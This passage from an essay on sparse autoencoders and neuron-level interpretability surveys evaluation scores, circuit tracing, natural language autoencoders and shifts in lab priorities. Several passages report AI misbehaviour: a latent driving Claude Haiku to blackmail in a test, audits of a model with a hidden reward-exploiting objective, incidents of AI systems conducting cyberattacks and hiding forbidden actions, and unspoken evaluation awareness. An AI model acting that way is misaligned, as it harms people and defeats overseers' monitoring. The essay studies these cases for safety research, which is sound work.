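Training still shapes a large part of each of these SAEs, so they are less random than they sound. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn to make a latent active on recipes, for example. The interpretability score depends only on when the latent is active, so the language model that describes the latent will be given a coherent set of passages. Soft-frozen columns can learn too. A column with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that direction, which is not a match but is enough to carry useful information about the feature.

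The result may therefore give more reason to doubt the scores than to doubt SAEs. If an SAE with random parts gets 0.87 for interpretability, an ordinary SAE's score of 0.90 is hardly evidence that it has found the model's features, but nor is it evidence that it has missed them. Korznikov and colleagues likewise conclude that current scores cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Most of the evidence that made SAEs look successful in 2023 and 2024 concerned reconstruction and interpretability, so this removes much of it.

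Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probing and even causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, as Heap's team found for SAEs. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to pictures of people.

### Which scores to trust

Chanin's May 2026 audit of *SAEBench* helps us judge the gaps between the trained and partly random SAEs. Chanin scored one *Gemma Scope* SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two scores must be before the difference is probably real. The threshold for interpretability was 0.016, so a gap of 0.03 is probably real, though small. The thresholds for two parts of the causal editing score were 0.004 and 0.075, so a gap of 0.01 may be due to chance.

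Chanin also scored SAEs repeatedly during training and found that two of the scores could fall as training went on. One was the score for removing unwanted associations, which had also misjudged the perfect SAE. The other measures whether deleting latents can damage a classifier for one class, such as a particular profession, without damaging classifiers for related classes. Judged by these falling scores, an untrained SAE would seem better than a trained one, and Chanin advises against using either score. The most reliable score was based on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues used for their negative result in 2025, although Chanin assessed how well it ranks SAEs against one another, not against linear probes.

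An average over all latents can also hide problems in the ones that matter most. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of SAEs, with dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents. The ten most frequently active latents accounted for 7.8% of all latent activity on an input in the median SAE, and for more than 30% in some. These dominant latents were harder to interpret than the rest and more often had near-duplicates in the dictionary. Ten bad latents barely affect an average over 100,000, but a researcher who traces a model's answers back to latents will encounter them repeatedly. Google DeepMind had noticed a similar problem in March 2025 and tried to eliminate it through training. Greater sparsity may make the problem worse. In SAEs for GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang found that fewer active latents went with more dominant ones in 17 of 18 combinations of size and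 design.

Changing a model's activation along a direction can change its output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss this known problem, which a small invented model can illustrate. Its activation has two entries. The first is 1 for texts about France and −1 for other texts, but it has no effect on later layers. The second determines the output and is normally always 0. The diagonal direction, halfway between the two entries, distinguishes texts about France from other texts. If a researcher takes the reading along that direction from a text about France and copies it into the activation for another text, the activation changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output changes too. The experiment seems to confirm that the model uses the direction, but the output changed only because the edit made the second entry nonzero, which doesn't happen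 when the model runs normally.

Switching off a latent can also wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use it. If the model reaches an answer by two routes, switching off a latent on one of them may change nothing. For claims about how a model works, Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore want researchers to test alternative routes and to separate the effect of the edit from that of reconstruction error. Few of the early demonstrations with famous latents would meet this standard.

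### Features that persist

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) provides the best recent evidence for SAEs. It addresses the old objection that SAEs of different sizes find different features, as do SAEs that differ only in their random starting point. This variation is strange if a model has one true set of features.

Peng and colleagues assume that a model represents every text as a sum of at most K features from a long list. They prove that if the texts are varied enough, no other list can describe every text exactly with fewer than K features per text, and any shorter list must use at least 2K features for some texts. The proof requires every combination of K features to occur in some text, at many different strengths, a condition that real texts can meet only roughly.

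They then prove what they call the recovery principle. An SAE too small to hold the whole list will learn approximately the most common features on it, provided it keeps a suitable number of latents active. To explain why it would learn these rather than blends of features, they imagine somebody who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins a single word for the pair. To describe a tree alone, this person needs another word that means "without the sidewalk", so the description is no shorter than it would be with separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

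The principle leads to three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two large embedding models.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Many features in a small SAE reappear in all larger ones | About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in all five larger sizes |
| SAEs trained on different texts share many features | Pairs of SAEs trained on five kinds of text shared 26–59%. For PCA the figure was mostly 0% and at most 15% |
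| Large enough SAEs contain both broad features and the narrower ones beneath them | For word prefixes, geography and species, recovery at every level was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents |

The third result is the most surprising. Researchers already knew that a broad feature in a small SAE often splits into narrower ones in a larger SAE, as if "France" and "Spain" had replaced "Europe". Many took this as a sign that the features depend on the size of the SAE. Peng and colleagues predicted that the broad feature would return in an even larger SAE with room for both it and the narrower ones, and in some cases it did.

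These results are hard to explain if SAEs cut activations up arbitrarily. They also fit part of what Korznikov's team found, since the SAEs in the artificial test recovered mainly the most common features. But those SAEs had a latent for every feature, and three of the four designs still missed most features, so a large enough dictionary does not guarantee that an SAE will recover them. The artificial space may be too crowded to meet the theory's requirement that feature directions not overlap too much.

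The 70% also amounts to only about 2,900 features, or 2% of the 131,072 latents in the largest dictionary. If SAEs find common features first, only a very large SAE, or one trained on specially chosen text, would find a concept that is rare in the training data, as evidence of scheming might be.

Peng and colleagues studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. This is the bigger limit for the question of what a model uses, because the SAEs worked on that final list and no later layers could use the features. The experiment shows that SAEs repeatedly find similar parts in these lists, but not that a chatbot computes its answers with such parts. Some of the agreement may come from the texts, because many kinds of text cover the same common subjects.

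### Whether neurons needed replacing

Researchers built SAEs because they thought neurons were too confusing to read, and in 2023 the evidence for this looked strong. Anthropic reported low interpretability scores for neurons in its one-layer model, and researchers at OpenAI judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable even by their most generous measure.

Nick Cammarata, who started that OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, has since rejected the conclusion. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's informal essay from October 2026, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and it departs from Goodfire's earlier enthusiasm for SAEs. The essay attracted wide attention, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught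 Sam Altman’s Eye*.

In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a group of connected neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons for later layers to read out, and used it to introduce the idea of superposition. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no second published example with the right structure. If so, an influential idea depended more on one observation by respected researchers than its followers realised. But later researchers also had evidence from *Toy Models of Superposition* and many reports of polysemantic neurons in language models.

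Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with changes to its architecture that help deep layers learn. With the same network size and training data, the changes raised the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks use superposition when they run out of neurons, neurons in the smallest versions should have mixed unrelated things. Instead, they stood for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This tests the hypothesis directly and is the best evidence in the essay, but it concerns image classifiers.

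Cammarata reports preliminary audits of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign, or pole, can play a different role. Roughly 90% of poles had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The audits used better tools than the 2023 studies and covered a different kind of model, so the figures do not show how much neurons themselves have changed.

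The percentages also depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy" early in training, then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and counts such offshoots as related, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages change with such choices and with how far one looks into weak activations, and treats them as a rough guide.

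Some superposition would remain even if neurons were readable, because superposition is not the same as polysemanticity, as the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. In a large language model, more than a million neurons add their output to the residual stream, a shared list of only a few thousand numbers, so their output directions have to overlap however clear each neuron is. Most of the SAEs in the 2025 tests worked on the residual stream, where this problem remains.

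### How many neurons a prediction needs

The neurons in this debate belong to the parts of a model called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. In many current models, a neuron computes

a = SiLU(g·x)(u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

and adds a·w to the residual stream. Here x is the MLP's input, and g, u and w are directions fixed in training. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so g·x acts as a gate. If g·x is 3 and u·x is −2, a is 2.86 × −2, or about −5.7, and the neuron adds −5.7w. An SAE latent also has a direction that it reads and a direction that it writes, but researchers train it afterwards to imitate the model. A neuron is part of the model's own computation, so the remaining questions are whether its output matters in a given case and whether people can describe it.

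In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and two other Goodfire researchers tried to answer both for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLPs, called experts. They set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and what its output affects, and grouped these connections into a small number of functions per neuron. Most neurons had a single function or one that mattered far more than the others.

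AI agents also experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text 95% of the time. That test is fairly easy, and Korznikov's results give reason not to rely on such scores. A harder test involved switching a neuron off, which makes the model's predictions worse, and then replacing its activity with activity that a model had predicted from the description, one token at a time. Where the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues still call some neurons genuinely polysemantic.

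The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) soon tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, counting how many neurons each had to keep per token if loss could rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons required fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number required still rose.

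| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Goodfire's figure also left out one expert that the model uses for every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, Goodfire's method kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, while a more efficient way of choosing neurons needed 12%. This weakens the claim about sparsity but has little bearing on the claim that most neurons have one main function, which the group plans to test next.

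Nobody can read 286,000 neurons to explain one token. Putting an SAE in each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, with 100 latents active in each, would leave only 2,600 latents to read, but it would damage the model far more. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a single SAE usually makes a model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Bushnaq also warned that a given rise in loss is much worse for a model whose loss is already low, so Goodfire's 2.9% could be more serious than it sounds.

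Explaining one answer takes fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's abilities. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, had already shown that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs for this purpose. Arora and Wu had also worked on *AxBench*, where simple steering methods outperformed SAEs. If neurons give equally short explanations, an SAE requires extra training and adds reconstruction error for little benefit. Shafran, Geiger and Geva take a middle course in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. They look for groups of neurons that act together, because an SAE trained on the residual stream is not directly tied to the model's computations.

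Another reply to Goodfire concerns the texts used for testing. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that safety researchers most need explanations for unexpected behaviour, and wants neuron descriptions tested on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test is a reason to take this seriously, because the information that SAEs lost in it hardly mattered until the prompts became unfamiliar.

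### What neurons add to the output

Many neurons look confusing because researchers describe what activates them and ignore their effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron is active on a question about password-cracking software and on another about the author of a Gospel. The questions have little in common, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, as in John the Ripper and Saint John.

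Shone and Dunlap, who did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, read the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, a tool that estimates which words a direction in the activations will eventually make more likely. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the model. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

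The 1% is not comparable with Cammarata's 90% because it counts occasions on which a neuron mixes concepts, so a neuron that has unrelated functions at different times can still pass. The reading also depends on the J-lens, which averages over many text positions, some very noisy. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) reported an improved version that discards much of this noise.

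In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their descriptions and outputs, without training anything. These neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The detection result resembles the one that discouraged Google DeepMind from working on SAEs, because a method that uses labels again performed better. Neurons come with the model, so anyone who can run it can try them before training an SAE.

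## Did the field follow DeepMind out?

If researchers were copying the leading labs, work on SAEs should have fallen after March 2025, even among groups with no new evidence of their own. But a fall alone wouldn't prove copying. The studies of steering, random networks and probing came out between January and March 2025, so anyone who dropped SAEs that spring may have been responding to those results. DeepMind also published its experiment along with its decision, so researchers who followed DeepMind may have been convinced by the experiment.

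Papers also lag behind researchers' decisions about what to work on. A team may need months to finish a project, and conference review takes several more, so many SAE papers from late 2025 came from projects chosen before the announcement.

The negative results mostly concerned concepts that people could already name and label. Groups that used SAEs to discover something new, or to trace how a model reaches an answer, learned little from those results about their own work. If these groups abandoned SAEs too, copying would be the more likely explanation.

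The leading labs also disagreed. Anthropic, whose team had the most standing in the field, kept building on sparse latents. In the simple cascade model, two opposite choices cancel out and the next researcher acts on their own signal. But a researcher who only wanted to follow a prestigious lab could have stayed as easily as left, so continued work on SAEs does not show that researchers were thinking for themselves.

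### How much SAE work continued

No reliable count of SAE papers at the main machine learning conferences in 2025 and 2026 is available, so nobody can say whether their number fell, or by how much. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work in a neighbouring area, applying light tools such as steering and probing to concrete safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a model completely.

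A figure for one year can't show whether people moved into this category from SAE research. The category also overlaps with SAE research, since its list of work includes Anthropic's auditing game, in which some teams used SAEs to look for a model's hidden objective.

Indirect evidence suggests that much SAE work continued. In late 2025, DeepMind researchers described "a surge of recent work using SAEs". In November 2026, 20 months after the announcement, Shone and Dunlap wrote that most interpretability tools were built on learned features such as those from SAEs and transcoders, directions such as probes and steering vectors, or models that describe activations in words. They were arguing for using neurons, which few tools did, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the popularity of SAEs.

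Social scientists and others who generate hypotheses from text also continued to use and extend SAEs in 2025 and 2026. That fits the view that people respond to evidence, because DeepMind's experiment had little bearing on their problem and they had favourable results of their own. But many of them had never belonged to the mechanistic interpretability community, so its leaders may have had little influence over them.

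### DeepMind's second set of SAEs

DeepMind did not leave completely. On 19 December 2025, nine months after its announcement, it released a new collection, Gemma Scope 2, for its Gemma 3 models (Google DeepMind, 2025). The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes JumpReLU SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The first collection had covered every layer of only the two smaller Gemma 2 models.

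Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges that the team had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs. Releasing tools for others is compatible with that decision, and the team had said in March that SAEs were still useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. The team had also suspected that the SAEs in its harmful-intent experiment captured too little about conversation. The new collection addresses this by including, for every SAE trained on a base Gemma 3 model, a version fine-tuned for the chat model.

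McDougall and colleagues say they wanted to support the growing number of people who use SAEs to study "model biology" and to analyse the circuits behind complex, multi-step behaviour. Anthropic had made both kinds of work prominent in March 2025, so some of the growth probably came from people following Anthropic. DeepMind also added tools that span several layers, including cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic had used. In its March 2025 post, DeepMind had listed transcoders among the methods it considered unlikely to transform the field any time soon.

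The technical paper is dated 16 September 2025, three months before the release. By then the surge was already large enough for DeepMind to respond to, which is hard to reconcile with a widespread abandonment of SAEs that spring. However, some of the surge may have come from projects that began earlier.

### Circuit tracing at Anthropic

Anthropic published its circuit tracing work in the same month as DeepMind's announcement. The work must have been under way for a long time, so it can't have been a reply. Anthropic aimed to follow a computation through a model, one latent at a time, and see which intermediate steps led to an answer.

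A cross-layer transcoder makes this possible. Each of its latents reads the model's state at one layer and helps to predict the output of the MLP in that layer and in all later ones. Researchers run the model on a prompt, find the active latents, and calculate how much each contributes to the ones that come after it. They hold the attention pattern fixed, which determines how much information moves between tokens, along with some scaling factors. The contributions then simply add up:

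Contribution of latent s to latent t = aₛ(dₛ·wₜ)

Here aₛ is the strength of the earlier latent, dₛ is what it has written into the model's state by the time the later latent reads it, and wₜ is the direction that the later latent reads. If aₛ is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, the earlier latent adds 1.5 to the later one's reading. The reconstruction error also contributes to the reading, so the researcher can see when the latents leave much of it unexplained. Drawing the largest contributions as arrows gives an attribution graph for that one prompt.

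Probes are a poor alternative here, because a probe can show that a concept is present at some layer but not what caused it to appear or what the model does with it afterwards. The probing results therefore gave Anthropic little reason to stop.

Anthropic's researchers kept using such latents. In September 2025, Jermyn and Gurnee studied how features relate to learning from examples in a prompt. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner examined the practical problem that latents with very similar descriptions can have quite different effects. When Claude is asked the colour of grass, two latents that both seem to mean "green" activate. Turning one down changes the answer to red, while turning the other down has no effect.

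This is because the two latents feed into different latents. The first connects to latents for naming colours, including one for saying the word "green". The second connects to latents for hex codes, the strings of digits that programmers use for colours. Turning the second down does change the answer when somebody asks for the hex value of green.

Goel, Kauvar and Turner then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out that latent by ranking each group. The score ran from 0 if the right latent came first to 1 if it came last, so random ranking would average 0.5. When Claude was given only the passages that activate each latent, the average was 0.457, hardly better than chance. It fell to 0.381 when Claude was also given the latents that each one feeds into, and to 0.355 when the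 words each latent makes more likely were added as well.

The researchers had chosen latents that looked alike, so the usual descriptions were bound to do badly, but these are the descriptions most people read when they browse latents. The result also matters for safety work. When the researchers turned up each of several latents related to desperation, only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario. It was also the only one whose connections suggested acting on desperation rather than just discussing it.

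A month later, in the June 2026 update, Der, Kamath and Thompson called SAEs "a valuable tool" for studying behaviours that matter for safety, but complained that the output is unwieldy. If 100 latents are active on each token, a 500-token reply produces 50,000 activations to interpret, many of which concern syntax or word choice.

To fix this, they averaged the model's activations over a whole turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages, which leaves only about 100 active latents for the reply. They tested it on an open Chinese model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Given a list of turn-level latents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the matching turn from ten candidates 74% of the time, compared with 95% when given latents from an ordinary SAE. But it preferred the turn-level latents 77% of the time as a description of the whole turn. These tests again compared two kinds of SAE, so they don't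 show that either is better than asking a language model to summarise the conversation.

### Describing activations in words

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that does without a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description z in ordinary language. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to work out what the activation was. Training makes the average of this error small:

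‖h − R(z)‖²

R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate of h, and training adjusts the reconstructor's weights in the usual way to bring that estimate closer to h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because its output is words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. It generates several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to produce those that led to accurate reconstructions.

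This objective doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to people, and in some early runs they turned into garbled text while the error kept falling. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude, and by penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. The method explained about 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this initial training, and 60–80% after full training. They also paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so the verbalizer was probably not hiding much information in its choice of words.

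One case shows why the team values the method for discovery. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before anything in the prompt suggested it. So the team looked for faulty training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

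The verbalizer's descriptions also contain invented details. For example, a description may include a particular Korean king when the text is only about Korean history. The team therefore trusts general themes more than specific claims, and gives more weight to a claim that recurs over several tokens.

The team still used SAEs to check the descriptions, and the two mostly agreed. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, and Claude reported the correct 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph supported this by showing that a latent for numbers ending in 91 had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

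SAEs did worse as a tool for auditing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective from the auditing game. Agents that could read the new descriptions sometimes found the cause of the misbehaviour without access to the model's training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. They had latents for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for exploiting the known biases of reward models, the idea that linked those habits.

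The comparison somewhat favored the verbalizer, which started as a copy of the model under investigation. Its weights already held traces of the documents that had planted the objective, while the SAE was trained only on general text. In an earlier study, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained partly on those documents. Auditors do have the model's weights in practice, so this is a fair advantage. But the verbalizer's results also depended on the layer used. When the team trained it two thirds of the way through the model, its descriptions no longer mentioned reward models. Agents that could search the documents directly did well without either method.

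Kantamneni also led the study of probing on 113 datasets, so at least one person behind the new method had first-hand evidence of what SAEs do badly. We would expect this if people learn from their own tests. The new method still trains on reconstruction, the quantity that DeepMind thought it had relied on too much in 2024, but the first paper on the method also tested it against other tools on an auditing task.

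Anthropic wrote in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, that tools like SAEs had taught it a great deal but "don't speak for themselves", because people still have to interpret their output. This complaint is more about convenience than about whether SAEs find real features.

### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced a larger change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had mainly pursued a long-term agenda of "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing what a model does at different levels of abstraction.

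Lindsey's first reason was that "interpretability is needed for present-day safety work", and two developments had made that need more urgent. One was that models increasingly solved problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic had found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better at doing so than its earlier models, and OpenAI had reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If people can no longer catch problems by reading what a model writes, they have to look at its activations.

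The other development is a series of incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability.

These reasons concern what safety work now requires, and they would apply even if SAEs had done everything people hoped. An SAE could help to monitor a model or investigate an incident, as could a probe or a natural language autoencoder. But one of the original arguments for SAEs was that they would make full decomposition possible, and that argument matters less to a team whose main aim is no longer full decomposition.

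The new descriptions had already shown why monitoring activations might matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never stated this suspicion. They also found signs in two ordinary coding sessions (4%), but both were conversations about designing evaluations.

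Anthropic and Google DeepMind would probably have moved in a similar direction without paying attention to each other, because both were seeing the same change in their models. The timing is consistent with Anthropic following DeepMind. DeepMind had published its pragmatic vision on 1 December 2025, almost exactly a year earlier, and Lindsey dates the shift in Anthropic's priorities to the year between. But Anthropic also had its own evidence, from its models' reasoning and from incidents it had to investigate. Anthropic had also influenced DeepMind. Nanda counted Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the cases that had shaped DeepMind's change of strategy.

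### OpenAI and Goodfire

OpenAI kept using SAEs for at least some time after March 2025. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), its researchers studied why fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. They compared SAE latents before and after the fine-tuning and found a latent for toxic characters that largely controlled the misbehavior. Nobody had to label toxic characters beforehand, so this is another case of SAEs working well for discovery.

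OpenAI also tried to make models that need no SAE. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, published in November 2025, describes small models trained with most of the connections between neurons absent, which makes the remaining ones easier to trace. Elhage and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2022 as an alternative to dictionary learning. The approach doesn't help with models already trained in the ordinary way.

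In 2026 OpenAI took an interest in Goodfire, the start-up that once sold steering with SAEs and now argues for neurons. The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI's staff spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. It also reported that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research during those talks. On 16 November OpenAI named Goodfire one of four outside organisations that would assess its models from within the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

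None of this shows what OpenAI thinks of SAEs. A company with an urgent problem may want experienced people whatever method they prefer, and buying the start-up would have brought in the whole team. But OpenAI's interest could affect what others do. Students and investors notice when a leading company considers paying more than $5 billion for a start-up, and few of them can check the start-up's claims about neurons.

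### Is a new convergence forming?

Neurons are the obvious candidate. Cammarata's essay came out in October 2026, the paper by Tigges and colleagues on 10 November, and Shone and Dunlap's two posts on 23 November. The paper and the posts appeared too close together for one to have prompted the other's experiments. But the teams had some connection, as did the teams behind the first SAE papers in the autumn of 2023. Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire, and Shone and Dunlap did their work at Anthropic.

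The tools also arrived quickly. On 9 November, Neuronpedia (2026), the site where many people browse latents, added 8.6 million neurons from nine models. Its earlier announcements that year had featured natural language autoencoders and then, in July, the Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap later used to read their neurons' outputs. Anthropic had developed both. These posts show what the site promoted, not what people used, but newcomers tend to start with the tools they can find most easily, and in 2026 many of those came from Anthropic.

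The same announcements show attention moving among several methods, and the June additions include more SAEs. This looks less like 2024, when one method dominated. Shone and Dunlap's results may still attract people to neurons. In their second post, for instance, they used neurons to help show that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide dangerous knowledge without removing it.

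Critics have been much faster this time. Within weeks, inneratom-ai challenged Goodfire's sparsity result, and Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with trained methods from the start. By contrast, the large comparison of SAEs with probes came 17 months after the first SAE paper. Neurons are easier to test because nobody has to train a dictionary first, but researchers may also have learned to ask for baselines earlier.

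Herding would be hard to recognise from the number of neuron papers alone, since methods that need few resources and give good early results attract people for sound reasons. The order of events would be more informative. It would be difficult to explain by evidence if many groups took up neurons before anyone outside Goodfire and Anthropic had confirmed that most neurons have one main function, and continued after careful tests failed to confirm it. It would be equally suspicious if groups with good results of their own dropped neurons because Goodfire had moved on.

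Published papers are a poor record of these choices because they appear late and leave out many failed projects. Applications to mentoring programmes such as MATS are a better record because they show what newcomers want to study, and why, before they have any results. A programme could compare the applications it received before and after March 2025 to see whether people lost interest in SAEs as the negative studies came out or only after DeepMind announced its decision. It could make the same comparison for neurons after October 2026, while applicants still remember what persuaded them.
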